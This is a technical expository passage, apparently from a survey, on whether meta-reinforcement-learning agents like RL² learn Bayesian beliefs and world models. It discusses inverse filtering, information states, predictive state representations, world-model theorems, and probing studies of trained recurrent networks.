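That is the Bayesian prediction from the table, although nobody applied Bayes' rule to get it. Among runs that share a history, the proportion from each task equals that task's posterior probability, so fitting the average outcome of those runs amounts to conditioning on the history. For example, if a trainer draws coins with uniformly distributed biases, the next toss is heads in 60% of the runs that begin with two heads and a tail. Ortega and colleagues say this turns a hard sequential inference problem into a regression problem. They describe the memory of a well-trained coin predictor as a machine whose states are counts of heads and tails.

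There is good evidence for the prediction case. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compared the predictions of trained transformers, which are not recurrent, with the exact Bayesian answer on regression problems simple enough for that answer to be available. The gap shrank quickly as the transformer received more examples of a new problem, and had essentially vanished after three or four.

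Training the network on reward produces the same filtering. Humplik and colleagues define the objective as the expected return in each task, averaged over tasks with weights p(i). Across training runs that share a history, an action's average return is its expected return under the posterior given that history. Suppose that after its first move the robot can take a shortcut, which returns 8 on average on a firm floor and 0 on a slippery one, or a detour, which always returns 4. In the 700 runs in which the first move succeeded, the shortcut averages (450 × 8 + 250 × 0) / 700, or about 5.1, so training favours it. In the 300 runs in which the first move failed, the shortcut averages about 1.3, so training favours the detour.

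But the conclusion is weaker for reward than for prediction, because log loss penalizes any wrong probability, while reward training penalizes only wrong actions. In this example, an agent does best by taking the shortcut after a success and the detour after a failure. It would earn just as much with a belief of 0.99 after the success as with the correct 0.64, or with only a record of whether the last move worked. The argument therefore shows that a fully optimized agent will act as if it had computed the posterior, but not that the network's activity encodes the posterior. Humplik and colleagues themselves note that many tasks can be solved optimally without the full belief state.

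### What the argument assumes

The network only needs enough memory to distinguish histories that call for different behaviour. A two-armed bandit with 100 pulls, for example, has 4¹⁰⁰ possible histories but only about 177,000 possible sets of final counts. Mikulik and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to measure a recurrent network's effective capacity precisely, so they chose their network sizes by trial and error.

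Training also has to find the optimum, or come close. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a policy that can depend on the history in any way is sufficient for optimal behaviour in a POMDP, and hence in meta-RL, but training may not find the best such policy. In recurrent networks, gradients can vanish or explode as they pass back through many steps. Akuzawa and colleagues add a difficulty specific to RL², which has to learn to represent the task and to act on that representation simultaneously, from reward alone. On short bandit tasks, at least, Mikulik and colleagues found that trained networks performed almost exactly as well as the optimal policy.

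Finally, test tasks must come from the training distribution. A task from outside the family may fit none of the candidates the weights contain, but a change in how often familiar tasks occur is enough to cause errors. If 90% of test floors were firm, the belief that a floor is firm should be 0.64 after one failure. A robot that trained where half the floors were firm would arrive at 0.17, which is correct for its training distribution, and would take the detour in the example above when the shortcut was the better choice.

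### Training a belief network on task labels

Humplik and colleagues made the inference easier to learn by adding a separate recurrent network, the belief network, and training it to predict a description of the task, such as the location of the goal, from the agent's experience so far. The designer of a meta-RL experiment can usually supply these descriptions because they know which task the agent is in, even though the agent can't observe it directly. The networks that choose and evaluate actions receive the activity of the belief network's last hidden layer as an extra input. The agent needs the task descriptions only during training.

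The belief network is trained with log loss, which works for the same reason as in the floor example. Among all the runs with a given history, the true labels occur in the proportions given by the posterior, so a flexible enough network that minimizes the loss will output something close to the posterior. Since the policy cancels from the posterior, the network can also learn from runs produced by earlier versions of the agent. Reward plays no part in its training, so the network is optimized only for inference.

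The comparison agent was an LSTM trained on reward alone, essentially RL² with a different outer-loop algorithm. Humplik and colleagues trained on 100 tasks in most environments and tested on 1,000 new ones. In four other, harder environments, including one where a simulated cheetah had to discover its target speed and one where a rolling robot had to find a target from noisy rewards, the agent with the belief network outperformed every agent trained without labels. It also outperformed the LSTM on a bandit with 20 arms. The one exception they mention was a simple search task, when the agents were trained with an algorithm that could not reuse old runs.

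Their most demanding environment, Numpad, is a three-by-three grid of tiles that a robot must visit in a hidden order. There are 704 possible sequences, and the robot may have to remember events from more than 100 steps earlier. The belief network's output can be read directly here. Once the robot had discovered that the first two tiles were the lower left and the bottom centre, the network gave probability for the third position only to tiles next to those two. Consecutive tiles are always neighbours in this family of tasks, and the network had evidently learned this and was using it to narrow down the current task. Even so, after training on 90% of the sequences, the agents did not fully generalize to the rest.

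Alver and Precup cite this work as support for their own view, writing that adding a belief network left the final qualitative behaviour of the RL² agent unchanged, as they would expect if the LSTM was already estimating the task. This is compatible with Humplik and colleagues' results only if "qualitative" refers to the agent's strategy and not to how well the agent carries it out. Two agents can both search first and then go to the target while one does it considerably better, and Humplik and colleagues report better final performance as well as faster learning. If the reward-trained LSTM had already computed an accurate posterior and made full use of it, a second estimate of the same thing should not have helped. The improvement could reflect poor beliefs in the LSTM or a policy that used good beliefs badly, and scores alone can't distinguish the two.

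## How much of a model is required

The update formula shows that an accurate model of P, O and R is enough to compute exact beliefs. Alver and Precup treat such a model as a requirement, but it may not be necessary. A device might arrive at the same beliefs in another way, and an agent might earn just as much reward without exact beliefs.

### Reading P and O back from an update rule

Suppose an engineer has a sealed state estimator that computes exact beliefs. The engineer can set its belief to any value, enter an action and an observation, and read the new belief. If the engineer can work out P and O from these readings, then any device that produces the same readings must contain the same information, however it is built.

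For each action a and observation o, let

M(s,s′) = P(s′|s,a) O(o|s′,a)

This is the probability that the environment moves from s to s′ and then produces o. If the agent doesn't see its rewards, the new belief is

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) M(s,s′) / Σₛ Σₓ b(s) M(s,x)

where x runs over all states. M therefore determines the update. The engineer has to go the other way, from the update to M and from M to P and O.

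The engineer first makes the estimator certain of one state s. The new belief is then row s of M divided by its sum. Repeating this for every state gives each row of M up to an unknown positive factor, provided no row is all zeros.

Suppose another matrix N produces the same updates as M, so that each row of N is the matching row of M times some factor k(s). When the belief is split evenly between states s and t, the two updates agree only if k(s)M(s,·) + k(t)M(t,·) is a multiple of M(s,·) + M(t,·). If the two rows are not multiples of each other, k(s) and k(t) must be equal. If they are multiples of each other but some third row is not a multiple of them, both factors must equal the third row's factor. So if M has rank two or more, meaning that its rows are not all multiples of one another, N must be M times a single factor.

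That leaves one unknown scale for each observation. Since observation probabilities sum to one, adding the true M's over all observations gives P, and each row of P sums to one. The engineer therefore looks for scales that make every row of the sum of the scaled M's add up to one. Only one set of scales does this if and only if the vectors of row sums, one for each observation, are linearly independent. With the scales fixed, P is the sum of the M's, and dividing an entry of M by the matching entry of P gives O.

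The Tiger problem shows this working. In the version where the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 before each growl, the engineer enters "listen" and "growl on the left" from three different beliefs that the tiger is on the left. A belief of 1 becomes 0.981, a belief of 0 becomes 0.386, and a belief of 0.50 becomes 0.85. The first two readings show that the rows of M are multiples of (0.981, 0.019) and (0.386, 0.614). The third shows that the upper row has about 3.5 times the weight of the lower one, because only that weighting averages 0.981 and 0.386 to 0.85. The readings for a growl on the right are the mirror image. Only one pair of scales then makes the rows of the total sum to one, and it gives this matrix for a growl on the left:

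| | Tiger now on the left | Tiger now on the right | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger was on the left | 0.765 | 0.015 | 0.78 |
| Tiger was on the right | 0.085 | 0.135 | 0.22 |

The matrix for a growl on the right has rows (0.135, 0.085) and (0.015, 0.765). Adding the two matrices gives P, with 0.9 for staying and 0.1 for switching. Dividing 0.765 by 0.9 gives 0.85, the accuracy of the agent's hearing. Any device that produces the correct beliefs, even a lookup table, contains the probability of staying and the hearing accuracy in some form.

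The condition on rank matters too. If the tiger moves to a random door before every growl, the old belief is irrelevant, and the new one is always 0.85 after a growl on the left and 0.15 after a growl on the right. A different tiger would produce the same two beliefs, so the readings can't distinguish it from the first. It could choose the left door 70% of the time, with the agent hearing a growl on the left 95% of the time when the tiger is there and 39% of the time when it isn't.

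Engineers call this kind of problem inverse filtering. Mattila, Rojas and colleagues studied it for hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions, in *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (2020). They proved that two different models can't produce the same updates if all entries of P and O are positive and the columns of each matrix are linearly independent. With n states, the updates from n + 1 suitably spread beliefs for each observation are enough to identify the model, which is why three beliefs were enough for the tiger problem.

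Their task was harder than the engineer's because they saw only a sequence of beliefs and didn't know which observation had led to each one. In simulations with five states and three observations, their algorithm usually recovered both matrices from about 50 beliefs, far fewer than their rough estimate of 375.

The algorithm was intended to work out how good an adversary's sensors are. But because it relies only on the algebra of the update, it recovers the adversary's estimates of P and O even if they are wrong. Likewise, the readings from the Tiger agent that assumes its hearing is 70% accurate would give 0.70, whatever its actual accuracy.

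### Common factors cancel

Suppose the agent has a sensor that shows red 30% of the time and blue 70% of the time, whatever the state. When it shows red, the correction step multiplies the probability of every state by 0.3, and rescaling cancels that factor, so the beliefs don't change. Blue has no effect for the same reason. An estimator that assumed red appeared 50% or 99% of the time in every state would always compute the same beliefs.

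The derivation fails at the step that determines the scales. The matrix for red is 0.3 times P and the matrix for blue is 0.7 times P, so their vectors of row sums, (0.3, 0.3, …) and (0.7, 0.7, …), are multiples of each other. The engineer can still recover P by rescaling either matrix until its rows sum to one, but can't recover O. Similarly, once each M is known up to scale, the proof by Mattila and colleagues requires only an invertible P to recover P, but it also requires the columns of O to be linearly independent to recover O.

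Since common factors cancel, the estimator needs only likelihood ratios from O, which measure how much more probable an observation is in one state than in another. The red and blue sensor is an extreme case because all its ratios are 1, but useful observations can also leave O undetermined. Suppose the tiger is sometimes silent when the agent listens, equally often behind either door, and its growls are as informative as before. A growl on the left still takes the belief from 0.50 to 0.85, and silence doesn't change it. These updates are the same whether the tiger is silent 10% or 50% of the time. With two states and three possible observations, the three vectors of row sums can't be linearly independent, and the same problem arises whenever there are more observations than hidden states.

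The estimator can compute every belief perfectly without knowing how often the tiger is silent, but that number matters for planning. If the tiger is silent half the time, the agent needs two listens per growl on average, compared with about 1.1 if it is silent 10% of the time. This difference can affect whether another listen is worth its reward of −1.

If the agent sees its rewards, the engineer can apply the same derivation by treating each pair of observation and reward as a single observation. But in the Tiger problem, the reward of −1 for listening cancels out of the update, so the engineer can't recover it.

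In meta-RL, most of P can cancel. Suppose a robot is looking for a hidden goal, and its wheels slip 20% of the time regardless of where the goal is. A slip gives no information about the goal's location, so the estimator needn't model how often slips happen. In the corridor that Alver and Precup used, the goal is at one end or the other. The agent moves in the same way in both tasks, so the rules of movement cancel, and the estimator only has to model what happens when the agent reaches an end.

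Their statement is therefore too strong even for a device that computes exact beliefs. Such a device needs only the parts of P, O and R that distinguish the hidden states from one another. In the Tiger problem with switching, those parts are enough to determine P and O completely, but in the corridor they amount to very little.

### Acting well with a different summary

An agent trained on reward does not need exact beliefs for their own sake. In the standard Tiger problem, a counter is enough to carry out the best plan, which is to wait to open a door until one side is two growls ahead. The counter adds one for a growl on the left, subtracts one for a growl on the right, and returns to zero when the agent opens a door. It distinguishes the same histories as the belief does without using probabilities. The same plan is best whether the agent's hearing is 85% accurate, as in the standard problem,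 or 90% accurate, so someone watching the agent behave perfectly could not tell the two accuracies apart.

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give a general account of which summaries are good enough. They call a summary of the history an information state if it has two properties:

- Together with the next action, it gives the same expected reward as the full history would.
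- Together with the next action, it gives the same probabilities for the next value of the summary as the full history would.

They prove that an agent can plan optimally with any such summary. The belief state and the full history both qualify, as do some summaries much coarser than the belief state. Suppose the baby's room has a television showing random static, which has no effect on the baby. The carer can't predict the next observation from a summary that ignores the television, because part of that observation is static. But the summary is enough to predict the rewards and its own next value, so it is an information state. In another of their examples, the environment and the rewards are symmetric between a position s and its mirror image −s, so the agent needs only the distance from zero.

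Subramanian and colleagues' machine-maintenance example bears more directly on whether an agent needs P. A machine wears out through a series of stages, and the operator can see its condition only by stopping to inspect it. Computing a belief about its present condition requires the probabilities of wear, but the operator could instead remember its condition after the last inspection, repair or replacement, and the time since then. This pair is an information state, and updating it requires no knowledge of the probabilities or costs. As Subramanian and colleagues point out, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm could then learn which action to take for each pair. The probabilities of wear would still influence the learned policy, since they affect which actions are best.

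A slightly inaccurate summary also causes only a limited loss of reward. Suppose it predicts each expected reward to within ε, and its own next value to within δ on a suitable measure of distance between distributions. Planning with it then loses at most twice the sum of these errors over the remaining steps, with each δ weighted by how much future value it can affect. For example, in a ten-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, if the reward predictions are off by at most 0.01 and the predictions of the next summary misplace at most half a percentage point of probability, the agent loses at most 0.65 out of a possible 10.

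These results show that certain summaries are sufficient, but a successful agent may not need one. For example, if the same action is best in every situation, an agent with no memory can be optimal.

### Predictions in place of hidden states

The summaries so far differ from the belief mainly by omitting information. A predictive state representation can keep all the information in the belief that bears on future observations, without referring to hidden states. It consists of predictions about tests. A test pairs a sequence of actions with a sequence of observations that might follow, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions.

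For the baby, one suitable test is to ignore the baby for a step and hear crying. Call the probability of this p. Right after a feed p is 0.17, and when the baby is certainly hungry it is 0.80. If the carer ignores the baby and it does cry, the new value is

p′ = 0.89 − 0.072/p

and if it stays quiet, the new value is

p′ = (0.152 + 0.01p) / (1 − p)

After a feed, p is 0.17, and two ignored steps with crying raise it to 0.47 and then 0.74. Another feed returns it to 0.17, and singing has its own formulas. A carer who used these formulas would know exactly as much as one who tracked hunger, since the probability of hunger is always (p − 0.17)/0.63. But the formulas refer only to crying, and their numbers combine P and O without either function appearing separately.

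Singh, James and Rudary (2012) explain when this is possible in *Predictive State Representations*. They imagine an infinite table with a row for every history, a column for every test, and a prediction in each cell. If the table has rank k, there are k tests, called core tests, whose predictions determine all the others by weighted sums. A POMDP with k hidden states never needs more than k core tests. The baby needs two, for crying and for quiet, and since their probabilities sum to one, a single number tracks both.

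The weights in these sums can be negative, unlike the probabilities in P and O, so predictive states are strictly more general than POMDPs with a finite number of hidden states. Singh and colleagues cite a system that needs only three core tests but that no such POMDP can reproduce. An agent could therefore predict everything in that system without having any P and O over a finite set of hidden states.

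The engineer could still recover P and O because the engineer began with beliefs about named states. An RL² network receives no list of states during training. If its activity tracks something like p, it has learned how the environment behaves, but it has not necessarily divided that knowledge into a transition function and an observation function.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

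Some theorems aim to show that an agent that performs well must have a model. People often interpret an early attempt, Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), as showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy must be deterministic. A policy that takes the same action in every state would meet this condition, but nobody could use it to predict anything about the system.

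Their own theorem concerns an agent that accepts goals. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice among several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and the agent must be able to see which state it is in. Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine every transition probability P with an error of at most

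√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.5, the limit on the error is 0.1 at n = 51 if the agent always has the best possible chance of reaching its goal. If the agent has only half that chance, the limit rises to 0.14. With 1% of the best chance, the limit would still be 0.1 if the agent kept this up for goals about 5,000 sub-goals deep. The guarantee is weak for rare events. At n = 51, a transition with probability 0.01 has a limit of about 0.02, so even a perfect agent may treat it as impossible.

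The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to estimate how often a robot's step succeeds in a certain place. The observer asks the robot to go there and try the step ten times, returning after each attempt, and to achieve either at most r successes or more than r. The robot's first action commits it to one of these results. If steps succeed 70% of the time, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect robot therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 6 and "at most r" when r is 7. The switch occurs at the median number of successes, 7, which gives an estimate of 0.7. The observer needs only the robot's first action for each value of r, with no access to its internal workings.

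Long goals are essential, because Richens and colleagues also prove that the behavior of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The guarantee on every goal matters less in practice than the theorem suggests. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, all the agents they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition function with a low average error, which fell at roughly the predicted rate as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

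*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. These agents must achieve more than half the best possible chance of success, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always achieve at least half and reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, much simpler goals are enough. The observer can offer the robot a choice between one success and several failures in a row. If the step succeeds with probability 0.3, a perfect robot prefers three failures (34%) to one success (30%), but prefers one success to four failures (24%). From those two choices, the observer can infer that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32.

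The same paper extends the result to partially observed environments, but the extension is less useful to Alver and Precup than it first appears. The theorem holds even if all states look identical to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually be in the right place and take the right action as often as the goal requires, and the transition succeeds with its usual probability each time. Knowing where it is wouldn't help the agent do better, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. Its only real decision is the first one, when it bets on one of the two results.

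This works because the goals refer to hidden states. Cifuentes notes that the conclusion fails if the goals refer to observations instead. If all states look the same, every policy produces the same observations, so an agent can be optimal for such goals without containing any information about P. A time penalty might also invalidate the proof, since random movement would no longer be optimal.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) treats partial observability in terms of predictions, using goals that are bets on tests. An agent with low average regret on a suitable range of these bets must have a memory that separates any two histories with different predictive states, because an agent whose memory merges them will lose some bets it could have won. Fair bets do not generally reveal the predictions themselves. A carer who must bet on crying or quiet at even odds will choose crying whether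 its probability is 60% or 90%. Threshold bets, which in effect vary the odds, allow an observer to recover the agent's predictions. These are the natural target when nobody has told the agent what the hidden states are.

### Why a single reward reveals less

An RL² agent is a recurrent policy trained for one goal, to collect reward over the whole run, and it can't be given another goal to test what it has learned. The theorem that Richens and colleagues prove doesn't cover such a policy, because it requires an agent that accepts goals and sees the full state. The theorem for partially observed environments doesn't cover it either, because it requires the agent to pursue goals defined by states it can't see.

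The example of the robot on a firm or slippery floor shows how much the change of aim matters. Its best policy was to take the shortcut after a success and the detour after a failure. If the two floors are equally likely, this policy is best whenever moves succeed more often on the firm floor, whether the success rates are 90% and 50% or 60% and 55%. From perfect behaviour, we can therefore infer only which floor has the higher success rate.

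Now suppose the robot has learned to respond to different values of the detour, and an observer can vary them. After a success, the robot switches from the shortcut to the detour when the detour is worth more than about 5.1. After a failure, it switches at about 1.3. Dividing these thresholds by 8, the value of the shortcut on a firm floor, gives the robot's belief that the floor is firm, which is 0.64 after a success and 0.17 after a failure. These beliefs imply that a success is 1.8 times as likely on a firm floor as on a slippery one, and a failure only 0.2 times as likely. The only success rates that fit both ratios are 90% on a firm floor and 50% on a slippery one. The observer can thus infer the robot's beliefs from its choices, and its model from those beliefs, but only because its choices can be observed at different values of the detour.

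A single reward can, however, sometimes require precise beliefs. Suppose the Tiger agent, instead of opening doors, had to place a guard somewhere along the wall between them, and were penalized by the square of the distance between the guard and the tiger. If the right-hand door is at 0 and the left-hand door at 1, the guard's best position equals the probability the agent assigns to the tiger being on the left. Mattila and colleagues use this principle to read an adversary's beliefs from its actions. They assume that they know the adversary's loss function and that its actions vary continuously in enough dimensions, and they leave discrete actions for later work. Standard bandits and simple mazes offer only a few discrete actions, so a wide range of beliefs can lead to the same choice.

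A long task narrows the range of beliefs an optimal agent could hold, since every history in which the agent has to choose adds a constraint. In a bandit task with 100 pulls, an optimal agent must correctly weigh many combinations of wins and losses, and a crude rule would fail on some of them. How tightly this constrains the agent's beliefs depends on the task, and no general theorem specifies it.

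Training can add another constraint. The RL² agent that Alver and Precup describe has a value layer, which learns to predict future reward from the LSTM's activity and is discarded after training. In the robot's task, this layer should predict about 5.1 after a success, which requires a belief close to 0.64. After a failure, the robot takes the detour, which always returns 4, so the layer should predict 4 whatever the exact belief.

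Richens and colleagues also describe an earlier theorem, by Richens and Everitt, about adaptation rather than goals. It shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. RL² trains a network to adapt, but only to the family of tasks its designer has chosen. If that family is two corridors that differ only in where the goal is, the agent needs to adapt very little and can succeed by remembering which end gave the reward.

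## What has been measured inside trained networks

An agent's choices often reveal little about its beliefs, so researchers have also compared the internal activity of trained networks with the belief computed using Bayes' rule. Studies from 2020 to 2023 mostly tested whether the activity contains the information in that belief. More recent studies also test whether the network's behaviour depends on that information.

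### Replacing the memory with the task identity

Alver and Precup compared the scores of two trained agents instead of examining their activity directly. One was an ordinary RL² agent, which keeps its activity for the whole trial. The other, which they call RL¹, had its activity reset after every episode but received the task identity as part of each observation from the second episode on. They reasoned that if the two agents performed alike, the RL² agent's activity must be serving as a belief about the task identity.

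They ran the comparison in two environments. Each had two tasks, which they used for both training and testing:

- **Bandit:** One arm always pays 1 and the other never pays. A trial is ten pulls, each of which counts as an episode. Both agents chose an arm at random on the first pull and the paying arm on the other nine, for an average reward of 9.5.
- **Corridor:** A goal worth 10 is at the left or right end. The agent sees its own position but not the goal, and a trial is two episodes. Both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and went straight to it in the second, with an average of 15.5 steps to the goal.

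These tasks are too simple to show that the network holds a graded probability. The belief about the task starts at 0.50 and becomes 0 or 1 as soon as the agent pulls an arm or reaches an end, so the network only has to carry one bit from one episode to the next. In the bandit, an agent whose belief rose only to 0.60 after a win would choose the same arms and also average 9.5.

The bandit doesn't require memory. An RL² network receives its last action and reward as inputs, so it could follow a fixed rule of repeating the last arm if it gave a reward and switching if it didn't. This rule also averages 9.5. In the corridor, the agent could keep moving in the direction of its last move and turn round at a dead end, provided the last action is still among the inputs when the second episode begins. A third agent, with its memory wiped and no task identity supplied, would have shown whether the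 RL² agent needed its activity at all, but Alver and Precup do not report one.

The same comparison wouldn't work in a noisier bandit. If the two arms gave rewards 90% and 10% of the time, an agent that knew the task identity would win 90% of its second pulls, while an agent with an exact belief would win only 82%, because a single pull leaves it 90% sure which arm is better. RL¹ would therefore outperform even a perfect estimator, and a fair test would have to give RL¹ the exact belief instead of the task identity.

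### Mutual information with the exact belief

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, directly compared networks' activity with the exact belief. They used recurrent Q-learning, which trains a network to predict each action's discounted return from the history so far. The agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Each network learned a single partially observed task, not a family of tasks. It received its last action and the current observation, but not its last reward.

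The measure was mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent, and it picks up any kind of dependence. A second network estimated it by learning to tell genuine pairs of activity and belief from shuffled ones, which gives a lower bound on the true value.

One task was a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees whether the treasure is up or down at the far junction. It then walks along a 50-step corridor without being able to see how far it has come. Nothing in the basic version is random, so the exact belief is always certain. There are 102 combinations of position and treasure location, and if all are equally common, identifying one takes log₂ 102, or about 6.7 bits. The mutual information rose with the return during training and reached about 6.5 bits in the best networks. No network with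 less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

That is far more than the agent needs to choose its actions. It can walk to the junction, which it recognizes on arrival, and turn the way the first observation indicated, so it only has to remember one bit. The networks probably encoded the rest because they had to predict returns. With the discount factor of 0.98, the treasure's value of 4 is worth about 1.5 at the start of the corridor and 2.4 halfway along, so an accurate prediction depends on the agent's position. Lambrechts and colleagues note that predicting returns generally requires a richer summary than acting does. An RL² network's value layer also predicts returns, so training it favors, to some degree, a richer summary in the LSTM.

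In other tasks the belief was uncertain. In one version of the maze, 30% of moves went in a random direction, and the best policies had at least 4.5 bits of mutual information. In another task, the agent climbed a mountain with only a noisy reading of its altitude, and Lambrechts and colleagues used a particle filter to approximate the belief. When the agent also didn't know which way it was facing, returns rose sharply as the mutual information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. Across five types of recurrent network, the correlation between mutual information and return was between 0.53 and 0.82 in each of the five tasks. The LSTM, which Alver and Precup used, was often among the worst on both measures.

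High mutual information between a network's activity and the belief does not by itself show that the network computes beliefs. The history determines the belief, so a network that merely recorded the whole history would score as high as possible. To test whether the networks were selective, Lambrechts and colleagues added up to four hidden variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. As training went on, most networks' activity carried more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. In the maze, this continued long after the return had levelled off. A network that merely recorded the history would have kept the irrelevant readings, so these networks were doing at least some filtering.

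Mutual information also can't detect certain errors in P and O. For example, the Tiger agent that underestimates the accuracy of its hearing gets many of its probabilities wrong. But each of its beliefs corresponds to exactly one correct belief, so its mutual information with the exact belief is as high as it can be. The measure therefore shows only that the agent distinguishes the right histories.

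### Linear readouts and untrained networks

A stricter test allows only a weighted sum of the network's activity as a readout. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, applied it to networks that learned to predict future reward but took no actions. In the tasks, which came from experiments on mice, a reward usually follows an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, and there is a pause before the next odour. The reward always arrives in one version and is omitted on 10% of trials in the other. The exact belief is a distribution over 25 hidden states, which correspond to how long the animal has been waiting for a reward or for the next odour.

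The best linear readout explained 61% of the variance in the belief after training in the version with reliable rewards, up from 38% before training, and 67% in the version with omissions, up from 41%. The activity of an untrained recurrent network with random weights still depends on its recent inputs, so a readout can recover much of the belief from it. With well-chosen random weights, Hennig and colleagues could predict future reward nearly as accurately as with the trained networks by training only the readout. A decoding result therefore means little without an untrained network for comparison.

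They also varied the size of the trained networks. Networks with only two units could predict reward accurately, but the belief was much harder to read from them than from larger networks. The larger networks had enough units to represent something close to the full belief, although the task did not require it.

Trained and untrained networks differed most clearly in how their activity changed over time. After an odour, the latest possible reward is 14 steps away. After a reward, the next odour is at least 10 steps away. The exact belief should therefore take longer to return to its resting value after an odour than after a reward. Activity in every trained network with 50 units showed this pattern, but activity in the untrained ones did not.

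The two versions of the task also require different updates. If rewards are sometimes omitted, 14 silent steps after an odour mean that no reward is coming, and the belief should return to the state of waiting for the next odour. Such a silence never occurs when rewards always arrive, so training does not determine what the network should do after one. All the networks trained with reliable rewards kept a memory of the odour for longer than any trained with omissions. The probability of an omission is part of P in Hennig and colleagues' formulation, so the experiment shows that a change in P during training leads to a matching change in the network's updates.

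In a third task, trials came in blocks of five with either small or large rewards, and the network had to infer which kind of block it was in, which is close to inferring a task identity. Between trials, the activity of an example network settled into a different state for each kind of block, and the two states stayed distinct for as long as the pauses between trials had lasted in training.

### Inferring the reliability of a signal

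*Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* (Schwarcz, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studies networks much closer to RL². They are LSTMs with 100 units, trained on reward alone, that receive the current observation, the last action and the last reward as inputs. Each trial begins in an unsafe state, which becomes safe with a fixed probability at each step. Acting ends the trial and earns a reward only if the state is safe. The agent sees only "go" and "no-go" signals. In the safe state every signal is "go", but in the unsafe state a proportion θ of the signals are also "go". The value of θ changes without warning between blocks of trials.

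Since θ is part of O, the agent has to estimate its observation function while using it. Suppose the state becomes safe with probability 0.1 at each step. If θ is 0.3, three consecutive "go" signals after a "no-go" raise the agent's belief that the state is safe to 87%. If θ is 0.7, reaching that level takes seven. An agent that assumed one fixed value of θ would act too early in some blocks or too late in others.

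The trained networks earned nearly as much as the Bayes-optimal agent. When θ changed, they also adjusted how long they waited in the first trial of the new block, before receiving any feedback from acting in it. Schwarcz and colleagues calculated the exact belief from the signals each network had received and used it to derive a decision variable, the probability that the state is safe minus the threshold at which acting becomes the best choice. The network's output tracked this variable throughout the trials, with an R² (the proportion of variance explained) of 0.82.

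Any policy that acts at nearly the right moments would have an output related to the decision variable, so this result partly follows from good performance. The network's activity provides more specific evidence. The direction in which it varied most matched the decision variable (R² = 0.91), and the direction in which it varied second most matched θ (R² = 0.87), which the network never received as an input.

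A running average of the signals would also correlate with θ, but it would overestimate θ by including the "go" signals from the safe state. An agent can avoid this error only by estimating the state and θ together. The networks outperformed a model that used such an average, which suggests that they did more than count signals. Of the studies described here, this one gives the best evidence that a network trained only on reward can keep a graded belief.

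### State machine simulation

Reading a belief from a network's activity at one moment does not show that the network updates it correctly at the next. Mikulik and colleagues addressed this by comparing whole state machines. Let N and M be two such machines, each with a function g that updates its state and a function f that computes its output. M simulates N if some mapping φ from the states of N to the states of M satisfies two conditions for every input x and every state s that N can reach:

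φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s))

f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s))

The first condition means that updating N and then mapping its state to M gives the same result as mapping first and then updating M. The second means that the two machines produce the same output from matching states. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

With real networks the match is only approximate. Mikulik and colleagues therefore gave an LSTM and a Bayes-optimal agent the same sequences of inputs, and trained a small network to act as φ in each direction. They measured two kinds of error:

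- **State dissimilarity** is the average squared distance between the mapped states and the states that the second machine actually reached.
- **Output dissimilarity**, in the bandit tasks, is the difference in reward between acting on the first machine's outputs and acting on the outputs that the second machine produces from the mapped states.

Mikulik and colleagues tested ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps. Only the bandit networks were trained on reward, and they earned almost exactly as much as the Bayes-optimal agent. Mapping the LSTM's states to Bayes-optimal states gave small errors in both state and output, but the reverse mapping sometimes gave considerable output dissimilarity.

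They think the LSTM probably keeps different states for histories that lead to the same belief. Suppose an agent pulls one arm twice, and either wins and then loses or loses and then wins. The Bayes-optimal agent has the same counts in both cases, one win and one loss. The LSTM may be in state A after the first history and state B after the second. Mapping LSTM states to counts is easy, because A and B can both map to the same counts. In the other direction, φ has to map one pair of counts to a single LSTM state. Minimizing the squared distance would put that state somewhere between A and B, where the LSTM may never have reached during training and may choose badly.

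Many such duplicates are possible because a bandit has far more possible histories than sets of final counts. Mikulik and colleagues point out that training doesn't explicitly reward the network for merging histories that call for the same behaviour. The activity of these networks is therefore best described as a sufficient statistic that isn't minimal. It contains the information in the belief, along with details of the history that an exact estimator would discard.

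Even the successful direction calls for some caution, because in the bandit tasks the state dissimilarity was often about as low for untrained networks as for trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own state, so φ can compute the counts from the history that the state identifies. For the bandits, φ had three hidden layers of 256 units, which is a lot of capacity for computing counts. An untrained network would have more trouble satisfying the output comparison, because it doesn't choose arms well.

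The method is still more demanding than decoding, which Kuo and colleagues criticize for measuring only correlations. In 2025 they extended the method to bandits whose payout rates change and to the Tiger problem.

### Changing the activity

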